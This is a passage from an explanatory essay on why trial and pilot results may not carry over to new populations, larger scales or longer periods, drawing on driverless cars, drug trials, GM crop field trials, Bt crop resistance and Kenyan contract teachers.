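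Incomplete records of human crashes can also distort the comparison. Waymo has to report even minor contact, while human drivers often report nothing. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* estimates that people would probably have reported only 22% of 736 driverless-car crashes to the police. Waymo allows for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. Waymo would still have the advantage, but underreporting might have hidden a smaller one.

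Drug regulators also find more safety problems when they look harder. For 13 of the cancer drugs that Mooghali and colleagues studied, the required follow-up studies included safety analyses. Twelve of those 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Part of that gap may exist because the FDA asked for safety analyses where it already suspected a problem.

The rule also assumes that the product stays the same. The computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out that the RAND calculation treats both the car and how people use it as fixed. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them by version would leave too few in each group.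 That is a fair statistical point, but an update could still introduce a fault that would not appear in data from earlier miles.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for the rule, because the harm no longer occurs at random. Suppose one instruction in a billion makes a system do something dangerous. A million ordinary uses will almost certainly miss it. Someone who searches methodically may find it in an afternoon and post it online, and from then on the rate of harm depends on how many people want to use it. In August 2026 Fortune, in a story to which Sataua links, reported that a prankster had arranged for 50 Waymo cars to be ordered to the same San Francisco street. More ordinary rides would not have exposed that weakness, since ordinary passengers don't coordinate their bookings. Regulators need people who try to break the system, and what those people find depends more on their skill,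 time and access than on the number of uses.

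## Carrying the result to other users and places

A trial's main result is an average over the people who took part. If a treatment helps some of them and harms others, the average depends on how many of each the investigators recruited. A regulator can't expect the same average in a population with a different mix, even if the trial was large and free of bias.

### Reweighting the average

Suppose a treatment adds 10 points to a health score in young patients and takes away 5 points in old ones. If 80% of the people in the trial are young, the average effect is

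0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = +7

In a town where 30% of the patients are young, the average effect is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5

The treatment is the same, and young and old patients respond to it as they did in the trial. But it does slightly more harm than good in the town, as it would anywhere that fewer than a third of patients are young.

Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity*, give the general formula:

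P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z

Here z is a characteristic such as age, and P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among trial participants with that characteristic when the investigators assign them treatment x. The asterisk marks the new population, so P\*(z) is the share of that population with characteristic z. The probabilities come from the trial, and the shares can come from a census or medical records. In the paper's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and use the formula to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average, without running a second trial.

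Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because the town's result depends mainly on old patients, who made up only a fifth of the trial. If scores vary equally in both age groups, a trial of 1,000 people with this mix estimates the town's result about as precisely as a trial of 390 people with the town's own mix. If the investigators recruited no old patients, there is no effect for them to put into the formula.

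### Differences that nobody measured

The formula is correct only if people of the same age respond the same way in both places, which requires that no unmeasured difference between the populations changes the effect.

Suppose the gain of 10 points among the young is an average. In the trial, 90% of the young participants ate well and gained 11 points, while the other 10% gained only 1. In the town, 40% of young patients eat well, so the young there gain 5 points on average. The true effect in the town is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2, while the formula predicted −0.5. If nobody recorded what the participants ate, nobody could detect the error from the trial data.

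Investigators can record more characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics already divide people into 1,024 groups, and many trials have fewer participants than that. They also have to choose the right characteristics. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age. In this example, skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers are the same ages but learn the language younger, the researchers should apply the Los Angeles average to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust it. The recorded data would look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why skill differs between the cities.

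The formula is also wrong for any variable that the treatment changes, such as a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug. The wrong weight is then the share of the new population that has high blood pressure before treatment.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A regulator can ask a company for its assumptions. A reviewer can check a claim that the effect depends on age and kidney function and on nothing else that differs between the two countries, whereas a warning that results may differ elsewhere is of little use because it is always true.

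### Supporting factors

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, uses a simple equation for each person's outcome to explain why a treatment that worked in a trial may fail elsewhere:

Y = a + bX + W

X is the treatment, W is the total contribution of other causes that act separately, a is a starting level, and b is the treatment's effect on a given person. In an ideal randomised trial, the difference between the two groups equals the average b times the difference in treatment.

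For Cartwright, b stands for all the supporting factors that the treatment needs to work, rather than a property of the treatment itself. For a drug taken every morning, these factors include patients who remember to take it, a pharmacy that has it in stock, and perhaps a meal to take it with. The average of b is guaranteed to be the same in two places only if every combination of these factors is equally common in both, which Cartwright expects to be rare.

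The main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined food for children with health measures and lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh then copied it. Save the Children UK reported that after six years malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as outside them, although carers had learned some of the lessons.

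One explanation is that many families gave the child the project's food in place of the usual meal, and passed that meal to someone else. Another is that the lessons reached the wrong people. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and where a mother lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law was in charge of the household's women. Cartwright concludes that the same principle may have held in both countries: extra food helps if the person who controls the child's diet knows how to use it. In Bangladesh, the project's food often replaced a meal instead of adding to the child's diet, and the mother often didn't control what the child ate.

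Official guides commonly tell readers to look for trials in places like their own. Cartwright thinks this is bad advice. It is vague, since the guides rarely specify which similarities matter. It is also wasteful, because the trial's mix of supporting factors was probably not the best one, and a place that adopts the treatment should aim for a better mix. This gives regulators a reason to set conditions on use. If a device worked in hospitals with trained operators, a regulator can require training and worry less about how common such training already was.

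Many economists are more optimistic. Cartwright quotes Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who think that people differ little enough for well-understood past results to be informative about the future. Past results clearly do carry over sometimes. Galileo measured gravity with balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Euler could use the same constant for cannonballs. But physicists had a theory that gravity is the same for both, which the rolling balls alone could not have shown. Drug regulators face an intermediate case. A drug's chemical action usually carries over better than the effect of a feeding programme, because people's bodies differ less than their households do, but the care that surrounds the drug may not carry over. Differences in care were one suggested reason why beta-blockers seemed to have a larger effect in Scandinavian hospitals than in southern European ones.

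### The extrapolator's circle

To find out whether the supporting factors are present, someone has to study the new place. This leads to a problem called the extrapolator's circle, which the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) gives a short version. Suppose a treatment works in the trial by changing Z, which in turn changes the outcome. A regulator who wants to be sure that it will work elsewhere could check that the treatment changes Z there, and that Z changes the outcome there. But those two checks would be enough to establish that the treatment works there, which makes the original trial redundant.

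Reweighting doesn't avoid the circle, because it only works if a characteristic such as age changes the effect by the same amount in both places. In Khosrowi's example, extra lessons may help pupils get more out of school in one population, but in another, classmates may look down on pupils who need them, and those pupils' results get worse. Adjusting for how many pupils have extra lessons would then push the prediction in the wrong direction. The surest way to check for such differences is an experiment in the new place, but that would directly measure the effect we were trying to predict.

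Steel replies that a partial comparison can be enough. Investigators work out the chain of steps between cause and effect in the population they have studied. They then check, in the new population, only a late step through which the whole effect has to pass. If the treatment changes that step in the same way, any differences earlier in the chain have not stopped the effect.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Scientists could not feed the poison to volunteers, so they studied how human cells process it. The cells processed it much as those of the susceptible animals did, which supported the conclusion that it causes cancer in people too. Some philosophers doubt that this avoids the extrapolator's circle, in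 which showing that the animals are similar enough to people requires already knowing how the poison affects people.

Drug regulators could use the same idea. Suppose a large trial abroad shows that a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Repeating the stroke trial locally would take thousands of patients and several years, but a trial of a few hundred local patients could show within months whether the drug lowers blood pressure as much as it did abroad. If it does, the foreign result on strokes becomes much more credible locally. The smaller trial doesn't check for side effects unrelated to blood pressure.

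Khosrowi objects that Steel's method is much harder to use for predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxin, so there were data on exposed humans, but when a product is new to a country, there are no data on its effects there. If no one in a region has ever had a free mosquito net, for example, statistics can't show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them.

Khosrowi suggests asking residents, who may already know that they would use the nets for fishing. Researchers can also test the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Neither step falls into the circle, because interviews can't reveal how many malaria cases the nets prevent. Residents' answers may be unreliable, though, especially if they think a certain answer will get them a free net.

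The circle is also less of a problem for a regulator than for a philosopher. A regulator who introduces the nets in one district and counts malaria cases makes the original trial partly redundant, but still finds out whether the nets work there. This requires a second trial, so partial checks are most useful where a second trial would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

### Why early sites flatter a product

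The product could do better or worse in a new place than it did in the trial. There is reason to expect it to do worse, because the places that agree to host a trial are often the ones where the product works best.

The clearest evidence comes from Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. The American company Opower sent households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving it. By February 2013, 58 electricity utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. Such forecasts are usually untestable, but the later trials made it possible to check this one.

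The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports based on early sites had put the saving at around 2%, so the error was a fifth to a third of that figure. In a national programme, an error of this size would amount to $560–920 million of electricity at retail prices. It arose even though Allcott had adjusted for household characteristics, much as the reweighting formula requires, and the early trials were randomised, large and spread across the country.

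The early sites were unusual in several ways. Utilities in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas adopted the letters sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added other households later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their savings were smaller. A utility that can send only a limited number of letters has good reason to start where they will do the most good.

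Results from medical trials may also fail to carry over to other hospitals. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation for hardening of the main artery in the neck, which admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and the number performed then nearly doubled. A later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. Hospitals that host trials are also generally larger than other hospitals, perform more operations and offer more advanced technology.

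Selection can also make results at the trial sites worse than they would be elsewhere, because an organisation keen to test new ideas may already run several good programmes, which leaves less for the new one to improve. But a regulator who knows only that a company chose its own trial sites should probably expect somewhat worse results elsewhere.

Repeating a trial at more sites helps less than it seems to, because even ten sites can share the same bias if they all volunteered for the same reasons. With one site, a regulator has to assume that the effect will be the same in the new place, which is rarely plausible. With many sites, the regulator only has to assume that the tested sites are typical on average. The remedy for shared bias is to choose the sites at random, or at least for their variety, but this is hard to arrange. When the US government wanted trials of job training in the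 1980s, researchers approached 200 centres and only 16 agreed.

For the energy letters, a randomised trial from another site still gave a better prediction than a non-randomised study at the site itself, so Allcott does not conclude that regulators should trust trials less than other evidence.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell genetically modified herbicide-tolerant (GMHT) crops in Britain. These crops survive a herbicide that kills almost every other plant, so farmers can spray later in the season, when the crop is already growing and the weeds are bigger. Conservationists worried that this would leave too few weeds in the fields. Weeds feed insects, and their seeds feed birds, whose numbers on British farmland were already falling.

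The government commissioned the Farm Scale Evaluations in 1999, before it allowed any commercial planting. Down To Earth's *On trial* called them the largest field trials yet held. The crops were maize, oilseed rape and fodder beet from Bayer, and sugar beet from Monsanto.

Researchers divided each field in two and chose at random which half would have the GMHT variety and which the conventional one. Both halves had much the same soil, weather and farmer, so those could not explain a difference in results. According to *On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (2003), there were 60 to 70 sites for each crop. Farmers sowed the spring crops (beet, maize and spring oilseed rape) from 2000 to 2002, and a fourth experiment covered winter oilseed rape. The comparison lasted one season at each site, and researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects before, during and after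 it.

The planners took more care over external validity than most investigators do. Rothery (2003), in *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, explains that they selected farms to cover the range of British regions and of farming intensity. *The contribution of spatial mass effects to plant diversity in arable fields*, a later study that used the data, notes that farmers controlled weeds on the conventional halves by their normal methods, with no herbicide prescribed. The comparator was therefore British farming as practised in those years, including whatever chemicals farmers used.

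Real farms vary far more than research plots. Squire, one of the scientists, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that the main worry was whether any effect would be detectable amid the variation caused by weather and ordinary farming. Protesters also damaged some sites, though too few to weaken the results much.

### What the fields showed

The team published its results for the spring crops in October 2003. GMHT beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds than the conventional crops, and the weeds left fewer seeds. GMHT maize had more weeds than conventional maize. The changes also affected many of the insects that live on weeds and the predators that eat those insects.

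Squire attributes the difference between the crops to the timing of the spraying. Farmers usually spray conventional beet and rape around sowing time, which kills the first weeds, but later ones survive beneath the crop and set seed. The herbicides used on GMHT beet and rape killed those later weeds too. In conventional maize, farmers already used a very effective group of herbicides, the triazines, which left few weeds for a new system to kill.

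*Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* (Firbank, Rothery and colleagues, 2006) reports a return to the fields to count the living weed seeds in the soil. The table gives the number in the genetically modified herbicide-tolerant (GMHT) half divided by the number in the conventional half. A value of 0.79 means 21% fewer seeds after the GMHT crop than after the conventional one.

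| Crop | Before sowing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Maize | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Spring oilseed rape | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

None of the differences before sowing was statistically significant, nor was the difference for beet after two years. The evidence is strongest for spring oilseed rape, where the halves were almost equal at the start. In maize, the half that would grow the GMHT crop already had 11% more seeds before sowing, so part of the later gap may have been there from the start.

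Before the results came out, critics doubted that the analysis would detect effects large enough to matter for wildlife (Thomas, 2003, *GM trials come a cropper*). Clark, Rothery and Perry (2006) checked this afterwards in *Farm-Scale Evaluations of spring-sown genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*. Of the 531 published analyses, 40% had more than 80% power to detect a 1.5-fold effect, meaning an increase of half or a decrease of a third. With a third fewer sites, only about half as many analyses would have had that much power.

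*Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, which also used the data, describes the trial's power as more than sufficient. That seems fair for the overall question of whether the crops changed farmland wildlife, since the main effects were clear and consistent. But the power was often insufficient for a single species. In 60% of analyses, the trial had at least a one-in-five chance of missing a 1.5-fold change.

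The results also seemed to hold across Britain. *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape* cites analyses in which the effects did not vary with year, site or location. This is good evidence that other British farms would see similar effects, but regional differences could have been missed. A comparison between northern and southern sites has about twice the standard error of the overall result, so detecting a regional difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many sites.

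The case for applying the results abroad was weaker. EU rules required the companies to send the results to the countries where they had applied for approval, which for maize was France. French officials would therefore have been judging the crop on results that depended on British weeds and spraying habits.

Another dispute was about how farmers would behave after approval. Supporters of the crops argued that farmers could leave more weeds elsewhere to compensate. Squire doubted this, because British farmers had widely adopted winter cereals and stronger herbicides over the previous decades without making up for the losses to wildlife. The trial could not settle the dispute, since it tested the crops as the companies recommended growing them.

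### The maize result and atrazine

In three-quarters of the maize fields, growers had treated the conventional half with atrazine, a triazine herbicide. The EU was about to withdraw atrazine and two related herbicides, so British farmers would soon have to control weeds in conventional maize some other way. The trial's main comparator would then no longer be in use.

Suppose, for illustration, that a GMHT half-field has 150 weeds, a conventional half sprayed with atrazine has 75, and a conventional half sprayed with another herbicide has 125. If three-quarters of the conventional halves get atrazine, they average 87.5 weeds, and the GMHT crop appears to have 71% more. If atrazine is then banned, every conventional field has 125 weeds and the GMHT advantage falls to 20%. If the other herbicides were weaker and left 160 weeds, conventional maize would be the better crop for wildlife, even though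 the GMHT field still had 150.

This applies the reweighting formula to the comparator. The trial gives the number of weeds under each herbicide, and the herbicides farmers will use after the ban determine the new shares. But the formula requires enough fields of each kind, and the trial had very few maize fields without triazines because its planners had deliberately copied farming practice at the time.

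In January 2004 the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment advised the government that GMHT beet and spring oilseed rape, managed as in the trials, would harm wildlife compared with the conventional crops. The committee expected no such harm from GMHT maize, but approved it only if farmers grew it as they had in the trials, and wanted the question reconsidered if herbicide use on conventional maize changed.

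A regulator can impose the first condition, because it concerns the crop that needs approval. But no condition on GMHT maize could keep the comparator the same, because the comparator depended on what other farmers sprayed on other fields.

In March, the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee objected that the comparison with atrazine was an unsound basis for approval. It wanted no commercial planting until new trials had tested the crop against conventional maize grown without atrazine.

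In the same month, members of the research team published a reanalysis of the trial data. Conventional plots sprayed with atrazine before the weeds came up had far fewer weeds than any other plots, which confirmed that atrazine had made GMHT maize look better. The team forecast that once the triazines were gone, conventional maize would have considerably more weeds than under early atrazine but still fewer than GMHT maize, so the GMHT crop would keep some of its benefit.

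The reanalysis counters the committee's strongest claim, that the maize result was worthless without atrazine, but it is weaker evidence than the trial itself. Only four of the sites the team analysed had used no triazines, and those four had more weeds than the team forecast for conventional maize in future. If they were typical of farming after the ban, the remaining benefit of the GMHT crop would be smaller than the forecast suggests. Randomly assigning the halves of each field prevented bias only in the comparison between the GMHT crop and the conventional one. Farmers had chosen their own herbicides, so fields with and without atrazine may have differed in other ways, such as how weedy they were to begin with.

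The government accepted the maize in principle on 9 March 2004. It required farmers to manage the crop as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm wildlife, and wanted the company to monitor changes in herbicide use on conventional maize. The crop's EU consent ran only until October 2006, and the company would need new evidence to renew it. The government also said it would oppose growing the beet and oilseed rape if they were managed as in the trials.

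On 31 March Bayer gave up its plans to sell the maize in Britain. It said the conditions and further delay would make the variety, by then five years old, uneconomic. British farmers never grew it commercially.

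## Looking for harms that appear only at scale or after years

Because Bayer withdrew its maize, nobody found out how it would have affected wildlife if it had been grown on half the country's maize land, or for ten years. A regulator who applies the result of the Farm Scale Evaluations to the whole country assumes that the crop affects a field the same way whether or not neighbouring farms grow it too.

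### When users affect each other

Statisticians use the term "no interference" for the assumption that a person's outcome depends on whether that person uses the technology, and not on how many other people do. This is usually close to true for a blood-pressure pill, but it can fail in several ways for other technologies.

Crowding is one harm that appears only at scale. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet side street saves them time when few people use it, but the street jams if half the drivers in town do. Widespread use can also change prices. A seed that raises yields by a tenth makes one farmer richer, but if every farmer plants it, the price of grain falls and buyers get much of the benefit. Users who depend on the same system may all lose it at once, as when a power cut stalls driverless cars across a city. Insects, weeds and bacteria evolve resistance to whatever kills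 them, usually faster the more people use it. A pilot of AI agents could miss similar problems if the agents deal mainly with people during the pilot but mainly with each other after release.

Suppose the harm that a technology does each year, in millions of pounds, is

s + 50s²

where s is the share of the population using it. The first term is the harm that each user does alone. The second comes from encounters between users, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of users. A pilot with 1% of the population records 0.01 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.015, or £15,000. The table compares the actual harm at higher shares with a forecast that simply scales up the pilot.

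| Share using it | Actual harm (£ million) | Forecast from the 1% pilot (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 13 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 51 | 1.5 |

The pilot correctly measured the harm at 1% adoption, but the harm at full adoption is 34 times the forecast. Repeating the pilot at 1% adoption in ten similar countries would make the estimate of 0.015 more precise but lead to the same wrong forecast.

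Comparing users with non-users in the same town can completely hide a harm that affects both groups equally. If a navigation app causes a jam that delays everyone by an hour, drivers with and without the app arrive equally late, and the investigators find no difference.

### Invasive plants and resistant weeds

Ecologists have tested how well short trials predict whether a plant will invade the surrounding land. A 2002 National Research Council review described work by Kareiva and colleagues (1996), who reanalysed a three-year British experiment on genetically modified and ordinary oilseed rape to see how the conclusions changed with the number of sites and years included. The errors often exceeded 100% of the quantity being predicted. The number of years mattered more than the number of sites.

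Extra years can matter more than extra sites. Suppose a plant's wild population halves in a dry year and multiplies by 20 in a wet one, and one year in five is wet. Over a typical five years it grows by a quarter (0.5⁴ × 20 = 1.25), so it will eventually spread. But a three-year trial has a 51% chance of including no wet year (0.8³), and the plant would then appear to be dying out. Adding sites in the same region would not help much, because they would all have the same dry years.

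Kareiva and colleagues had "so little faith in models and short-term experiments" to predict invasions that they called for extensive monitoring of any introduced crop with traits that could matter ecologically, such as resistance to disease.

Herbicide resistance in weeds is also hard to find in a small trial. Many herbicide-tolerant crops are designed to survive glyphosate. The National Research Council's *The Impact of Genetically Engineered Crops on Farm Sustainability* (2010) reported that farmers planted herbicide-resistant soybeans on more than 90% of US soybean land. Glyphosate replaced many of the herbicides they had used before, and they often sprayed it more heavily and more frequently. A weed that could survive glyphosate was therefore less likely to be killed by another herbicide.

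Suppose one weed in a billion has a mutation that lets it survive a herbicide. A trial of a million weeds has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a plant. If farmers across a country spray a trillion weeds, about a thousand survive, and they set seed in fields where the herbicide has killed their competitors. Even if the trial did include one, a single season would be too short for its descendants to become a problem.

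Weeds did evolve resistance, and this threatened one of the crop's benefits. Farmers who can kill weeds after the crop comes up can plough less, which reduces soil erosion. Between 1996 and 2008, the share of US soybean land under reduced ploughing rose from 51% to 63%, though some farmers chose the crop because they had already stopped ploughing. In *Genetically Engineered Organisms and the Environment*, Snow, Andow and colleagues (2005) listed reduced ploughing as a possible benefit of these crops, but warned that glyphosate use might not be sustainable if weeds adapted to it.

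### Predicting insect resistance before sale

Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill certain insects. Well before farmers could buy the seed, scientists expected insects to evolve resistance to these proteins. Early tests had shown that pests had the genetic capacity to do so. Researchers then ran simulations using estimates of how the insects bred and, in some cases, how common the resistance genes already were. Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, recalls that experts' models predicted resistance in as few as three years.

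A small field trial of Bt cotton could not have revealed the risk of insects becoming resistant, because it provides nearly ideal conditions for preventing resistance. When a few hectares of Bt cotton stand among thousands of hectares of ordinary cotton, nearly all the local insects grow up on ordinary plants. Any resistant insect that survives in the trial plot will almost certainly mate with one that is not resistant.

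The models supported recreating some of those conditions on commercial farms by having farmers plant part of their land with a non-Bt variety, called a refuge, where susceptible insects could survive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made refuges mandatory when it renewed its approval of Bt maize in 2001.

Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 gives resistance. Insects have two copies, so about one insect in a million has two resistant copies and about one in 500 has one. Suppose also that resistance is recessive, so only insects with two resistant copies survive on the Bt crop. Of 100 million insects, 95 million hatch on the crop and 5 million in the refuge. About 95 survive on the crop. Without the refuge, those 95 would mate with each other, and the whole next generation would be resistant. But the refuge insects outnumber them by about 50,000 to one, so nearly all the survivors'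 offspring have a single resistant copy and die if they feed on the crop. After one generation, the frequency of resistant copies rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.02 in 1,000.

If one resistant copy is instead enough for an insect to survive, about 190,000 insects survive on the crop, and resistant copies rise to 1.9% of all copies after one generation and 22% after two. With a refuge on half the land, they would reach only about 0.2% after one generation.

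Regulators learned from calculations like these which facts mattered, such as how insects inherit resistance and how much land the refuge covers. Researchers could measure inheritance in a laboratory, and the EPA could set the refuge's size as a condition of sale. The models also covered levels of planting that no trial had reached. But the National Research Council noted that some key figures were still uncertain when the crops went on sale, so the conditions could have been too strict or too lax.

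### How well refuges have worked

In *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability*, Tabashnik and Carrière call resistance "practical" when more than half of a population's insects are resistant and the crop works less well in the field. They count one case for each combination of a pest, a Bt protein and a country. There were three cases by 2005, 16 by 2016 and 26 by 2020. In *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt*, Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2026) count at least 35 cases in eight countries.

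Many pests have not adapted, though. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examined 73 cases from the first 25 years. In 30 of them the insects were as susceptible as ever, and in another 17 they had become less susceptible, but the crop showed no sign of failing. The number of species with practical resistance has stayed at 11 since 2020, so the recent growth in cases comes largely from the same pests becoming resistant to more proteins or in more countries.

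The best evidence for refuges comes from the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton. Tabashnik compares its history in the three largest cotton-growing countries. In India refuges were scarce, and the insect evolved resistance to two Bt proteins in less than ten years. In China resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. In the United States farmers planted refuges for the first ten years, and the pest stayed susceptible. A programme in Arizona then released 11.4 billion sterile moths alongside the Bt cotton, and in 2018 the government declared the pest eradicated from the country. The comparisons were not randomised and the three countries differ in many other ways, but fixed differences between them cannot easily explain the reversal in China.

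Another of Tabashnik's comparisons, between Australia and the United States, is weaker because the countries differed in more than the size of their refuges. Australia required refuges on 70% of cotton land when it introduced Bt cotton, and its bollworms were still susceptible about 20 years later. The United States required as little as 4%, and its bollworm was resistant to the first protein by 2002. The Australian and American bollworms are different species. American farmers also grew one-protein and two-protein cotton at the same time for eight years, which made it easier for the insects to adapt to one protein at a time.

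Rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat maize roots, show the limits of the approach. Scientists introduced the first Bt maize against them in 2003, and reports of resistance in the field began in 2009. EPA responded with stricter requirements in its *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance*. Newer Bt maize also kills rootworms through RNA interference, which blocks the action of a gene the insect needs. Tabashnik and Carriere (2025) found in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* that this maize suffered more damage where rootworms were resistant to Bt.

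Refuges work only if farmers plant them. Hurley's *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance with Insect Resistance Management Requirements* found that 72–76% of farmers surveyed in Minnesota and Wisconsin complied with the rules, compared with 79–96% in earlier studies that used a less complete measure. Farmers have a reason not to comply, because the farmer who plants a refuge pays for it while everyone benefits from slower resistance. They may also have little choice of seed, because companies bundle several Bt proteins into their highest-yielding varieties whether farmers need them or not, according to Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025). A study covered by Seed World's *The System Behind Bt Stewardship* (2026) argues that programmes to protect Bt maize should therefore address the seed industry, regulation and farm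 economics as well as farmers' compliance.

The Purdue article also describes a benefit that appeared only at scale. Rootworm numbers fell across much of the region after farmers adopted the maize, so many farmers no longer needed it. From 2014 to 2016, rootworm damage reduced yields by about 47.5 bushels an acre in western maize-growing states but only 8.5 in eastern ones, yet farmers in both areas used the maize at similar rates. Beckwith, in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*, reports that this overuse cost farmers an estimated $1.6 billion.

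Pests can sometimes regain susceptibility, as the Chinese bollworms did, but a regulator would be unwise to count on it. Christina DiFonzo, an entomologist quoted by Purdue, calls the loss irreversible. The corn earworm has become resistant to the older proteins, so American farmers now rely heavily on a newer one, Vip3Aa, against it. Wang and colleagues report that Vip3Aa still largely works in the United States, though there are early signs of resistance there and practical resistance in Brazil.

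### Kenya's contract teachers

When a programme grows, it often gets a new operator, and a worse result may be due to that change rather than the larger size. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a plan to hire extra primary-school teachers on short contracts, at much lower pay than permanent staff. Earlier trials had found that such teachers raised test scores. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the government could match a charity's results. They randomly assigned 64 state schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to get one through the government and 64 to get none. The contracts were identical. After about 17 months, scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools with no contract teacher, while in the government's schools they were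 only 0.02 higher.

Both programmes covered 64 schools in the same districts over the same months, so this comparison measures the effect of changing the operator, not the scale. The change of scale happened outside the trial, when the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country in October 2010, four months after the trial's first teachers started. The national teachers' union sued and called a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent.

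The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those hired through the government believed that the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those hired through the charity. A teacher who expects a permanent job regardless of results has less reason to work hard for a renewed contract. The gap between the two programmes was about half as large where the government's teachers had no contact with the union or with any of the 18,000. Bold and colleagues therefore tentatively attribute half of the gap to the national expansion. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the main comparison, because nobody randomised which schools the union visited.

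Differences between the operators may explain the rest. On average, the government paid its teachers three months late and the charity paid its teachers two months late. Monitors visited 85% of the government's teachers and 96% of the charity's.

Even the main result is uncertain. Pupils in the government's schools happened to have higher scores before the trial, and the gap between the charity's gain and the government's depends on adjusting for this. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government. With it, the 95% confidence interval for the government's gain runs from about −0.16 to +0.20, which includes the charity's result. *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, states too confidently that the government's version had no impact.

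The programme also changed as it grew. The trial's best results came from both paying teachers more and training the school committees that supervised them, though few schools tested this combination. The national programme left out the training, and Bold and colleagues had no data on how the 18,000 teachers performed. They also warn against concluding that governments can't expand successful programmes, since Kenya's government later ran a successful national deworming campaign.

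Separating scale from operator would take four groups of districts. The charity would hire the teachers in two groups, and the government would hire them in the other two. Each operator would staff a few schools per district in one of its groups and nearly every school in the other. Comparing one operator's two groups would measure the effect of scale, and comparing the two operators at the same scale would measure the effect of the operator.

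### Trials that vary the scale

A trial can measure a scale effect only if it compares places with different levels of use. One way is to randomise whole regions, so that nearly everyone in some regions uses the technology and nobody in the others does.

Suppose the country in the earlier example consists of 100 equal towns, and the harm comes from encounters between users in the same town. A pilot covering everyone in one town has as many users as a pilot covering 1% of people everywhere, but it records £510,000 of harm instead of £15,000. Multiplying £510,000 by 100 gives the correct national total of £51 million.

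Randomising whole regions reduces statistical precision, because people in one region, like patients in one hospital, are not independent observations. Bold and colleagues' main analysis covered 8,220 pupils in 174 schools. Scores within a school were so similar that, before adjusting for earlier results, these pupils provided about as much information as 500 unrelated ones. Randomising whole districts would have left even fewer independent units. Regions also have to be large enough to contain the effect. If insects fly or drivers commute between them, the comparison regions are affected too, and the measured difference is too small.

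Investigators can learn more by varying the share of users between towns. They might randomly assign each town a share of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, then randomly choose which residents use the technology. Comparing users with non-users in the same town shows how the technology affects its users. Comparing non-users in the 75% towns with residents of the 0% towns shows how other people's use affects non-users. The totals for each group of towns show how harm grows with use. In the example, the totals scaled up to the whole country would be £0, £3.4 million, £13 million and £28.9 million.

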